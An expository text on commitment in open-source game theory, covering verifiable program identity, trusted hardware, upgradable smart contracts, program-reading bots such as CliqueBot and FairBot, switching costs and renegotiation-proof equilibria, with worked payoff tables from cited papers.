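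The simplest fraud is to show one program and run another. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a cryptographic defence. The player publishes a short fingerprint of its program, and each output comes with a proof that a program with this fingerprint produced it from the stated inputs. A player that showed CliqueBot but ran a defector would need a proof that CliqueBot had defected against its own copy, which no realistic amount of computing could produce. Someone has to check the proof before the moves count, since a failed check afterwards wouldn't undo the defector's payoff of 5. The scheme also allows private inputs, so a careful reader would check that no hidden input could make the program defect.

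Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such proofs made neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, ten to twenty times slower to run. Most real systems at the time instead relied on monitoring players and penalising those who broke their commitments. That works badly if a single breach can pay far more than the penalty, and Sun and colleagues mention a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

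Special hardware slows a program down much less. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects the code inside it even from the machine's operator. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running there. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite a slowdown of at most 7% on recent Nvidia chips. They also list ways attackers have extracted information from such environments, for instance by timing how the processor uses its memory.

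An attestation identifies code by its fingerprint, which helps only someone who knows what that code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a player can prove its secret code ran faithfully without giving anyone a reason to trust that code. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about hidden data without revealing the data, could show that some secret program always cooperates with its copies, but not that a rival is running that program. The survey suggests having a language model audit the secret code inside a trusted environment and attaching the verdict to the code's fingerprint. Any attested move with the same fingerprint then comes from the audited program. A player facing this program no longer has to read its code, but does have to trust the auditor's judgement.

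Code can also stay exactly as the rival read it and still behave differently, because its behaviour depends on other code:

```
FrontProgram(own code, rival's code):
    run the program stored at address X
    make whatever move it returns
```

This front program can switch to defection without being edited. If address X holds CliqueBot when a rival reads it but a defector when the program runs, the program defects. An editable program can likewise call an unchangeable CliqueBot, then ignore its answer and defect.

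This arrangement is common on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. A contract's code can't change once it is on the blockchain, which is supposed to let strangers rely on it. Developers still wanted to fix bugs and add features, so many split a contract into a fixed part that users interact with and a replaceable part that contains the logic. A feature Ethereum introduced in 2019 also let them destroy a contract and put different code at the same address. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*, searched about 60 million contracts and identified 91,959 upgradable ones. Fifteen of those lacked proper checks on who could upgrade them, so potentially anyone could have taken them over. A rival who wants to know how a program will act therefore has to read everything the program calls and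 everything that determines whether its output takes effect.

The owner may still be able to replace the whole program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses secure devices that would let owners bind their computing hardware to a set of rules for a fixed period. During that time not even the owner could cancel the rules, and the device could prove to others that they were in force. Owners would be free of the rules once they expired, so under the proposal they would also commit to renewing them well before that date. A failure to renew would then warn the others while the old rules still held. In effect, rivals would learn of the change before anyone could act on it, as in the version of the game where every edit triggers a new reading.

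Commitment may not require fixing the agent's program. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) fix only the agreement and block any action that comes without a proof that it complies, so the agent can change its strategy freely.

### Making oneself easier to read

Access to a player's code is of little use to a rival who can't understand it. A cautious rival defects against a player whose program is too tangled to predict, just as it defects against one who can edit its program in secret. A player that can modify itself could respond by rewriting its program to be easier to predict. If this turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, the player's payoff rises from 1 to 3, so the rewrite is worthwhile if making it reduces the player's payoff by less than 2.

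A program benefits from being legible only if it can also read its rival and makes its cooperation depend on the rival's. If it always cooperates, a rival who reads it will defect. If only one of the two players is legible, they are playing the earlier game, in which one player can edit unseen, and both get 1.

A program simple enough for a rival to analyse may be too simple for its other tasks. The player also has to know how the rival will analyse it, since a form that one rival can read may be opaque to another. The rival's method of analysis can reduce this second problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that, unlike CliqueBot, programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate can accept programs written differently from themselves.

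A player can avoid much of the loss of ability by writing a small, transparent routine that makes its moves in one game only. The rest of the program can remain complicated. But the rival then has to check that the routine really controls the move, which again raises the problem that the player can rewrite the code that calls it. And if the routine has a bug, anyone who reads it can exploit it.

Legibility can also give away secrets. Players who don't want to show their code might ask a mediator to vouch for it, but Sun and colleagues warn that the mediator could be bribed to misreport and that no single player could prove it. Schlegel and Sun study a technical alternative in which a machine commits to forgetting: a copy of the reader could inspect the secret inside a trusted environment, report whether the deal is acceptable, and then lose everything else it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton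 (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, expect that computer systems could be much better at making their workings legible to others. They study players who can make disclosure conditional on what the others commit to.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Economists have studied commitment without any reference to code. In the two-stage games of Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, players first give up some of their possible moves, all at the same time, and then play the game with the moves they have left. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, gives a small example with its own payoffs, where player 1 chooses the row:

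| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 does better with b whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to b is b, so without commitments both get 1. If player 1 gives up b in advance, player 2 knows that player 1 will play a and replies with a, so both get 2.

Giving up a move in this way doesn't help in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 1 gives up defection, player 2 defects and gets 5. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional commitment of this kind leads to mutual cooperation in that game.

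Repetition makes a difference because a strategy for many rounds already contains responses to the rival. Renou shows that the power to commit can make efficient outcomes possible even when the Prisoner's Dilemma has a known last round. If player 1 can bind itself to grim trigger for ten rounds, player 2's best reply is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round. Without discounting, player 2 gets 32 and player 1 gets 27, whereas without the commitment both would defect throughout and get 10 each. The commitment has to last to the end, because if player 1 could edit its program before round ten, it would defect in that round, and cooperation would unravel from the end as usual.

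Ishii also shows that several stages of commitment can achieve more than a single stage can. In another example, each player has five moves, a to e. Without commitments, both play e and get 1 each. One stage of commitment, without randomising, can raise this to 2 each, with both playing d. With four stages, player 1 first gives up e, and player 2 responds by giving up d and e. Player 1 can then safely give up c and d, after which player 2 keeps only a. Both play a, so player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 10. Each step depends on the earlier ones being permanent. If player 1 could bring back e at the end, it would get 10 instead of 9, and player 2 would get −1.

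A different approach is to make each player's commitment depend on the other's, but this easily becomes circular. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Likewise, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments.

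Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by having commitments respond to each other instead of to the final moves. They define a commitment device as anything that picks a player's move based on which device the rival has chosen. It must pick a definite move for every device the rival could choose. For example, a shop could respond to the price in its competitor's advertisement, but not to the price the competitor ends up charging.

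Their example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a divorce in which each side may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everyone else. Either side can also do without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect, and no lawyer can tell in advance which it will be. With the usual payoffs, player 1 gets:

| Player 1's choice | Against a flexible lawyer | Against a tough lawyer | Against unaided cooperation | Against unaided defection |
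|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate unaided | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect unaided | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and it is strictly better when the other side has hired one too, so both sides hire one and each gets a payoff of 3. CliqueBot works on the same principle, except that it recognises only programs with the same text as its own, while a flexible lawyer recognises any lawyer of its type.

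Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two-player games, showing that commitment devices can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its threat-point payoff. This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem for programs because the players can also randomise together. For example, two firms might each decide whether to enter a market, where a firm gets 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. If the firms randomise separately, the best equal payoff is about 2.8 each on average, but if a fair coin decides which one enters, each averages 5.

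The devices produce the coin toss themselves. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and keep only the fractional part. If one player picks its number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other player submits, so neither can bias the lottery alone.

All of this assumes that neither client can intervene after the lawyers identify each other and before they act. A client who could dismiss a flexible lawyer after the other side's lawyer had settled on cooperation would defect in person and get a payoff of 5. The other side would foresee this and stop relying on the lawyer. Kalai and colleagues leave devices that rivals can't fully observe, and commitments that build up over time, to later work.

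Zhu and colleagues get the same conditional effect without having players read code. Each player proposes its own move, sees the other's proposal, and then accepts or rejects the combined plan. If both accept, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, both choose freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who rejects mutual cooperation gets 1 instead of 3, so proposing and accepting it is an equilibrium. The moves are still frozen once both players accept.

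### Why neither program moves first

When programs read each other, often neither can be said to move first, although in some games players may race to do so. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* proposes analysing commitment by the flow of information instead of by timing. Two decisions can be related in four ways: neither depends on the other, the second player's depends on the first's, the first player's depends on the second's, or each depends on the other. The last case is a loop, which is possible because each program can work out the other's move from its code.

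The different timings of the CliqueBot game fit this scheme:

| Who can edit after the reading | Player 1's program reads the version of player 2's that acts | Player 2 knows the version of player 1's program that acts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Yes | 3 each possible |
| Player 2 | No | Yes | 1 each |
| Both | No | No | 1 each |
| Both, with a new reading after every edit | Yes | Yes | 3 each possible |

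If neither player can edit their program, the two programs could run on different days and still cooperate. Neither player effectively moves first, because each program's move depends on the other's text and both texts are final. If player 2 can edit unseen, only player 2 can respond to the other's final text, so player 1 effectively moves first even if its program runs later.

Information can also flow one way on blockchains. Sun and colleagues describe how the party that orders transactions can see what other traders' programs will do, simulate the results, and insert its own trade just before or after theirs. The other traders cannot read that trade in advance, so the party has the same advantage as a player who edits last.

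Loops may have several consistent outcomes or none. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its rival will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Suppose two copies of FairBot play each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate. The copies' formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Both copies find it, and each player gets 3.

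RaifBot reverses the rule: it defects if it can prove that its rival will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Although it cooperates by default, the same argument now shows that two copies defect, and each player gets 1. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its rival will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. If it proved that its own copy would cooperate, both would defect, and the proved statement would be false. So if its formal system proves only true statements, it finds no such proof and cooperates, though it cannot prove that it will.

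When FairBot plays a copy of itself, or RaifBot plays a copy of itself, each program reads exactly the version of its rival that will act, yet the two pairs get different payoffs. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-fulfilling predictions, so a program that searches for proofs about its rival has to specify which one it tries to prove first.

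## When changing strategy costs something

So far, programs have been either fixed or free to change. Many players fall in between because they can always change their action or program but lose some payoff each time. This loss is called a switching cost. It can commit a player that has no other way to bind itself, because near the end of a game the player may lose more by changing than it could still gain.

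### Changing one's mind before a deadline

Economists usually model commitment by letting one player move first and forbidding it to change its move. Caruana and Einav, in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, object that this assumes who gets to commit, which is the main question. In their model, two players announce the actions they intend to take at a fixed deadline. Until then, they can change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs more the closer the deadline is. Each player receives a payoff that depends only on both players' final actions, minus the cost of that player's own changes.

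Their example is a market with one firm already in it, the incumbent, and another that may enter. The incumbent's payoff comes first.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If each firm moved only once, the result would depend on which moved first. If the entrant moved first, it would enter, because the incumbent would then do better not to fight, and the payoffs would be 5 and 3. If the incumbent moved first, it would fight and the entrant would stay out, for payoffs of 10 and 0.

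In the model, time runs from 0 to 20 and the firms take turns every 0.01. Switching at time t costs t, and the opening choices are free. Working backwards from the deadline:

- After t = 10, nobody switches. No switch can gain more than 10, which is what the entrant saves by leaving a market where the incumbent is fighting.
- Between t = 5 and t = 10, the entrant leaves if the incumbent is fighting. No other switch is worth its cost.
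- Just before t = 5, an incumbent that has tolerated an entrant starts to fight. This costs slightly less than 5 and drives the entrant out, which raises the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10.
- At any earlier time, an entrant that is in the market foresees this and leaves at once, because leaving later would cost more.
- Before t = 2, an incumbent that is fighting stops. The entrant will stay out anyway, so stopping raises the incumbent's payoff from 10 to 12 at a cost of less than 2.

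The incumbent therefore opens without fighting, the entrant stays out, and neither ever switches. The incumbent gets 12 and the entrant gets 0, an outcome that does not occur in the one-shot game, whichever player moves first.

The incumbent never has to fight because it would win if it did. If the incumbent fights while the entrant is in the market, each wants the other to give way. The incumbent gains 3 by giving way and the entrant gains 10, so stopping the fight is not worthwhile for the incumbent after t = 3, while leaving is worthwhile for the entrant until t = 10. When both have the same switching costs, the player that gains less by giving way is committed sooner.

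Making the threat sometimes lowers the incumbent's payoff. If entering an uncontested market were worth 6 to the entrant instead of 3, the incumbent would have to fight from start to finish. Otherwise the entrant could wait until just after t = 5, when starting a fight would cost the incumbent more than it gained, and enter then.

Sometimes a player opens with a move that it already plans to abandon. Caruana and Einav give this example:

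| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 13, 3 | 1, 10 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

U is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, but if player 1 opened with U, player 2 would choose R and player 1 would get 1. Player 1 opens with D instead, and player 2 chooses L to avoid ending up with 0. Once player 1 plays U, moving from L to R would be worth 7 to player 2, so player 1 waits until t = 7, when that move is no longer worthwhile for player 2. Player 1 then switches to U and gets 13 minus the switching cost of 7, which leaves 6. Both players know everything in this game, whereas economists often explain delays that lower payoffs by what players don't know about each other.

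Caruana and Einav's main theorem is that with two players and two actions each, neither the order nor the exact timing of moves affects the equilibrium, as long as both players can move often enough. This is because the players' incentives change at no more than seven moments, such as t = 10, 5 and 2 in the entry example. Between those moments each player's best choice in a given situation stays the same, so each player needs only one chance to move soon after each change. The exceptions are games with exact ties, such as those where both players' incentives change at the same instant.

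The theorem relies on a fixed deadline that both players know. The switching cost must also rise steadily from zero until it exceeds anything a player could gain by switching, and payoffs must depend only on the final actions. If payoffs accumulated throughout the game, player 1 in the last example would lose too much while it waited.

The result extends to two players with more actions, but generally not to three players. Suppose players 1 and 2 would each abandon a certain combination of moves at the first chance, and player 3 would benefit if player 1 left first but lose if player 2 did. Whether player 3 should bring about that combination depends on who moves next, however short the turns are. Caruana and Einav mention some games with many players, including a form of bargaining, in which the order of moves still doesn't matter.

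### Small costs and short rounds

Lipman and Wang (2000), in *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, study games in which payoffs accumulate in every round and both players know when the game will end. Without switching costs, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect in the last round and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. Lipman and Wang add a small, constant cost for changing one's move and make the rounds very short. If defecting for one round gains less than the switching cost, a player that has been cooperating won't defect in the last round, so the backward induction can't start.

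The cost also discourages punishment, because a player that has been cooperating must pay to start defecting against a cheat. Lipman and Wang compare the incentive to cheat with the incentive to punish. The incentive to cheat is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating against a cooperator, which is 5 − 3 = 2 with the usual payoffs. The incentive to punish is what it gains by defecting instead of cooperating against a defector, which is 1 − 0 = 1. They prove that if the incentive to punish is larger, mutual cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the incentive to cheat is larger, both players defect in every round.

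Suppose the game lasts 100 minutes, each round lasts a second, payoffs are per minute, and each switch costs 6. A switch that gains 2 a minute is worth making only if more than 3 minutes remain, and one that gains 1 a minute only if more than 6 remain. The second row of the table uses different payoffs: 4 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating against a defector.

| Payoffs | Incentive to cheat | Incentive to punish | Cheating can pay until | Punishing can pay until | Cooperation |
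|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 minutes before the end | 6 minutes before the end | Fails |
| 4, 3, 1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 6 minutes before the end | 3 minutes before the end | Possible |

With the usual payoffs, cooperation fails in the last round that begins with more than 6 minutes left. By the next round, punishing will gain less than it costs, so anyone who defects now will go unpunished. If the rival is about to cooperate, defecting gains about 12 for a cost of 6, and waiting only leaves less time to collect that gain. If the rival is about to defect, defecting still gains slightly more than 6. So both players defect, whatever happened before. Cooperation then unravels back to the first round, as it does without switching costs.

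With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, cooperation can survive. Suppose both players cooperate as long as both cooperated in the previous round. If either defected, they defect for as long as switching to defection is worth its cost, and after that they repeat their own last move. No player gains by departing from this rule:

- With less than 3 minutes left, cheating gains less than 3 and costs 6.
- In the last round in which punishing is still worthwhile, a cheat would escape, because the rival could respond only in the next round. But cheating gains about 3 and still costs 6.
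- Earlier, cheating brings in an extra 1/60 for one second. It costs 6, and the players then defect for the rest of the game, which pays the cheat 1 a minute instead of 3.
- A victim expects the cheat to go on defecting. Punishing gains the victim 2 a minute for at least 3 minutes, which covers the cost of 6.

The equilibrium is subgame perfect because the victim benefits from punishing. In general, if the incentive to punish is larger than the incentive to cheat, punishing is worth the switching cost whenever cheating is. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium with these payoffs, so switching costs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

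The payoff for cooperating against a defector played no part in the grim trigger calculation for endless games, but it is decisive here because the lower it is, the more a victim gains by punishing. The size of the switching cost matters much less, within limits. If it were below 1/60, players would gain by cheating in the last second, and cooperation would unravel as usual. If it were above 200, nobody would ever switch after the free opening move, so the players would effectively be playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma and would both defect.

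The same comparison determines the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma in Caruana and Einav's model, where a switch at time t costs t and only the final moves count. With the usual payoffs, defecting is worthwhile until t = 2 but punishing only until t = 1, so a player can defect between those times without being punished. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, defecting is worthwhile only before t = 1, and the other player has until t = 2 to respond. Neither player can end up with 4, so the only equilibrium outcome is mutual cooperation, with both players cooperating throughout.

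### Threats with several steps

Switching costs can do more than hold a player to one action. Lipman and Wang give this game:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 10 | 4, 4 |

L is always better for player 2, and player 1's best reply to L is U. Without switching costs, the players therefore choose U and L in every round of a game with a known end, with payoffs of 5 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. With small switching costs and short rounds, the only equilibrium has player 1 playing D and player 2 playing L throughout, with payoffs of 3 and 10.

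Player 2 achieves this with a threat: if player 1 plays U, player 2 will move to R, stay there until player 1 moves to D, and then return to L. Suppose again that a switch costs 6 and payoffs are per minute. Once player 2 has moved to R, giving in and returning to L would gain it 2 a minute, which is worthwhile only with more than 3 minutes left. Player 1 gains about 3 a minute by moving to D, because player 2 will then return to L, and this is worthwhile with more than 2 minutes left. Between those times player 2 can hold out and player 1 can't. Player 2 pays 12 for its two switches, but it gains 8 a minute, so it is willing to start. Player 1 foresees all this and opens with D to save the cost of moving there later. (The full proof is more complicated, because the players choose some of these moves at random.)

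Player 2 does better than if it could move first, when committing to R would give it 4 and committing to L would give it 2. Player 1 gets less than its threat point of 10/3. To guarantee 10/3, it would have to randomise between U and D in every round, and the constant switching would cost too much.

A slightly different payoff weakens the threat. If player 1 got −1 instead of 4 when it played D against R, the players would stay at U and L until about 2 minutes before the end, when player 1 would move to D. Before then, player 2 would know that player 1 was about to give in anyway, so it wouldn't incur two switching costs to make player 1 move sooner. Lipman and Wang explain that the threat is not credible just before that moment because it is so powerful once the moment arrives.

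### What people do when revising is expensive

These models assume that players already know their best strategies. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, tested what happens when people have to find them. They recruited 138 students at Purdue University and analysed the 74 who answered every question correctly in a quiz about the software. Each student wrote a set of rules, such as "if we both cooperated last time, cooperate", that determined their moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.98, giving an expected length of 50 rounds. Most students played ten games, each with a randomly chosen partner, although Romero and Rosokha had to stop two sessions early.

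Students in one group could edit their rules for free during a game, while those in the other paid 250 points each time they unlocked their rules, five times the highest payoff available in a round. Both groups had ten free minutes to write their rules before the first game and one free minute before each later game. The software allowed rules of almost any complexity, so a student could avoid the charge by planning for everything in advance. If people wrote their revisions into one larger strategy, as the absorption objection describes, the charge would make no difference.

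| | Free changes | Costly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Times a student unlocked the rules, per game | 2.37 | 0.18 |
| Cooperation rate, games 1 to 5 | 36% | 23% |
| Cooperation rate, games 6 to 10 | 57% | 27% |
| Cooperation in the first round, games 6 to 10 | 71% | 53% |

Cooperation rose significantly when changes were free and stayed about the same when they were costly. Romero and Rosokha also estimated which strategies best explained the students' moves. In the free group, the share playing tit-for-tat rose from 14% in the first three games to 36% in games 5 to 7. In the costly group, the share went from 15% to 17%, and always defecting remained the most common strategy.

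Cooperation was still rational with the charge. Mutual cooperation paid 38 points a round, mutual defection paid 25, and the highest payoff was 50. Grim trigger could therefore sustain cooperation if the probability of another round was at least (50 − 38)/(50 − 25) = 0.48, and in both groups it was 0.98. More likely, people learn to cooperate by trying out changes during a game, and the charge stopped them.

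Romero and Rosokha's simulations support this. The simulated players had a population of simple strategies that mutated and competed, and changing the chosen strategy was either free or carried a charge. Cooperation fell at first in both cases. It recovered when changes were free, but with the charge it recovered much later or not at all. Too much experimentation can also hurt cooperation, because choices become close to random.

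The experiment doesn't test Lipman and Wang's theorem, because the students didn't know which round would be the last and paid to rewrite their rules, not to change their moves. A student using tit-for-tat could switch between cooperation and defection for free. But the results show that a cost that helps players stick to a good strategy can also prevent them from finding one, a drawback the theorem leaves out.

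### Paying to discard options

Players can also commit themselves directly, at a cost. In Dutta and Ishii's *Coordinating by Not Committing* (2013), two players can discard moves in stages before a game, as in Ishii's examples, but they incur a small cost each time. A player can also give up the right to discard more moves, at no cost. When neither player wants to discard more, they play the game with the remaining moves.

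One of their examples is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but risk a low payoff if they try it alone:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 100, 100 | 20, 90 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 90, 20 | 80, 80 |

Without commitments, both outcomes on the diagonal are equilibria. But if the players expected to get 80 each, either could discard b. The other's best reply would then be a, and the player that discarded b would get 100 minus the small cost. The players also wouldn't both discard a and settle for 80, because if one was going to discard a, the other could keep both moves, play b anyway and avoid the cost. So if the players don't randomise over what to discard, the only equilibrium outcome is 100 each. They can reach it without discarding anything, because having the option to discard a move is enough.

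In Lipman and Wang's model, both outcomes of this stag hunt remain equilibria. If the players mismatch near the end, the player on a gains 60 by moving to b, while the player on b gains only 10 by moving to a. The player on a therefore switches, and the pair ends up at 80. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, let players revise their moves at random times before a deadline. They find that if one outcome is best for both players, it is the only equilibrium outcome.

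When players have more moves, it becomes important that they can give up the right to discard any further. Without that option, both players might discard their best move because each fears that keeping it would lead to something even worse. A player that gives up this right leaves the last decision to the other, and if their interests agree, the other will bring about the best outcome still available to both.

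When interests conflict, the order of concessions can matter. In one of Dutta and Ishii's games, player 1 has to discard a tempting move before player 2 can safely discard its own. If player 2 went first, player 1 would commit to its tempting move and get 7, leaving player 2 with −3. When player 1 goes first, both get 3 minus the cost.

The power to discard can also make both players worse off:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
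|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 8, 8 | 10, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | −1, −1 |

Without commitments, both players choose *a* and each get 8. With commitments, there is also an equilibrium in which both discard *a* and each get 6 minus the cost. If player 1 kept *a* while player 2 discarded it, player 1 would want to use it, player 2 would respond with *c*, and player 1 would get only 4.

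### When editing is almost free

A program can copy and edit itself easily, but even a small switching cost can affect its play. *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games* (Lipman and Wang, 2009) shows that the effect depends on the size of the cost relative to the payoff from a single round. A fast program plays short rounds, so it may have little at stake in each. If it plays a thousand rounds a second and cheating gains it 1 a second, cheating for one round gains it 0.001. A switching cost of 0.01 is ten times that gain, so it would prevent a defection in the last round.

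If the cost of switching becomes negligible even compared with one round, the usual results return. Games with a known end unravel, and the ordinary folk theorem holds in endless games with patient players. A cost that is large compared with one round can change endless games too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, players who care only about their long-run average could normally agree to a pattern that gives one of them more than 3. But if every switch lowers that average by a fixed amount, they can switch only a limited number of times. Neither will accept 0 forever while the other gets 4, so neither can average more than 3.

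A program wouldn't necessarily benefit from a higher switching cost. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024), in *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs*, find that when players are patient enough for their folk theorems to apply, a higher cost can't improve a player's best equilibrium payoff, apart from a small margin of error. A higher cost can help in short games or among impatient players, where it makes the player's commitments more credible. In their model, switches incur a cost in every round, so the total cost can keep growing without eliminating the average payoff.

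A program can also avoid a cost that applies only to edits by including its later behaviour in the original version, for example by cooperating until 3 seconds before the end and then defecting. Or it can leave its own code unchanged and start a modified copy that makes the remaining moves. Lipman and Wang's cost is harder to avoid because it applies to changes in the moves themselves. A cost on edits commits a program only if rivals can read the original version and the cost also applies when other code takes over the program's moves.

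The program must also be unable to lower its switching cost for free just before an edit, or a high cost would not commit it to anything. Caruana and Einav suggest that a player could choose its switching costs as one of its actions in the game, with a charge for moving between high and low costs.

Other parties can penalize edits even if editing itself is free. If a program could edit its copy of CliqueBot after its rival had read it, a deposit of more than 2, forfeited after any edit, would outweigh the gain from defecting. In a repeated game, rivals could defect against any edited program until they had read the new version. Each round of mutual defection would give both sides 2 less than cooperation, so both would gain by agreeing to keep cooperating, and the threat to defect may then deter nobody.

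## Punishments that a player would rather cancel

Grim trigger, which sustains cooperation when the discount factor d is at least 1/2, relies on a threat that both players would rather drop once one of them has defected. Suppose d = 0.9 and player 1 has just defected. If both programs run unchanged, each player gets 1 a round from now on, for a discounted total of 10. If the players rewrote both programs to start afresh, each would get 30. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that the victim might well propose to overlook the breach.

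If player 1 foresees this, it gains by defecting. It gets 5 now and 3 in every later round, a total of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, compared with 30 for cooperating. It would gain the same way by defecting again after the fresh start, so the threat no longer sustains cooperation.

Grim trigger is still subgame perfect, because subgame perfection only covers changes of strategy by one player at a time. A player who went back to cooperating while the other kept punishing would lose, so both players gain only if they change together.

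Ray (2006), in lecture notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows what this can cost with a game that two players play twice:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players can agree to play A in the first round, then B if both played A and C if either didn't. Without discounting, a player who deviates gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so both comply and get 7 each. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose B whatever happened in the first, since both prefer 3 to 1. Nothing then deters a player from deviating from A, and the best they can do is play B twice for 6 each. They would be better off if they could "turn off the conversation", as Ray puts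 it, after their first agreement.

### Equilibria that survive a second conversation

A continuation of an equilibrium is what its strategies prescribe after some history. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because one of its continuations gives each player 30 and another gives each player 10. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same condition, which they call internal consistency.

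Under weak renegotiation-proofness, play can still depend on history. If it couldn't, no threat would work and repetition would achieve nothing. A defection can move the players from one continuation to another, as long as at least one of them doesn't lose by the move.

The definition is called weak because it compares an equilibrium's continuations only with each other. Two programs that always defect satisfy it, because they have only one continuation. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it satisfies the weak definition and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with patient players, this rules out constant defection and leaves only payoffs where neither player can gain without the other losing. In some games, no equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof.

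Bernheim and Ray's stronger notion always has a solution. Under it, players can reject a better-looking alternative if that alternative is itself open to an objection that leads back, perhaps in several steps, to the original arrangement. In 1987, David Pearce instead allowed an arrangement to include punishments that hurt everybody. Under his definition, players abandon a continuation only if both would prefer even the worst continuation of some other self-supporting arrangement. They may accept a harsh punishment because any alternative would eventually require one just as harsh.

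### Penance

In notes from 1983 and 1984, Joseph Farrell claimed that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that it can if the punishment benefits the player who carries it out.

Suppose player 1 defects. In the next round it does penance, which means that it cooperates while player 2 defects. Then both go back to cooperating. If player 1 refuses and defects again, its penance starts over in the following round. With d = 0.9, the totals from each point onward are:

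| Situation | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cooperating | 30 | 30 |
| Player 1 is about to do penance | 27 | 32 |
| Both are carrying out grim trigger's punishment | 10 | 10 |

Player 2 does not want to cancel the penance, because an immediate fresh start would reduce its total from 32 to 30. Player 1 would like to cancel but needs player 2's consent. Neither of the first two rows is better for both players, so the equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof, provided that player 1 prefers doing penance to refusing, and cooperating to defecting in the first place.

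Compare penance with refusal. A player that does its penance gets 0 now and 3 in every later round. A player that refuses gets 1 now, 0 in the next round when it does its penance after all, and 3 from then on. The two differ only in the first two rounds, so penance is at least as good when

0 + 3d ≥ 1 + 0d, or d ≥ 1/3.

To deter the first defection, two rounds of cooperation must be worth at least as much as a defection followed by a round of penance:

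3 + 3d ≥ 5 + 0d, or d ≥ 2/3.

The second condition is stricter, so a single round of penance sustains cooperation only if d is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. This gap comes from the payoffs. In Farrell and Maskin's example, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and both thresholds are 1/3 because being exploited for a round hurts the offender more.

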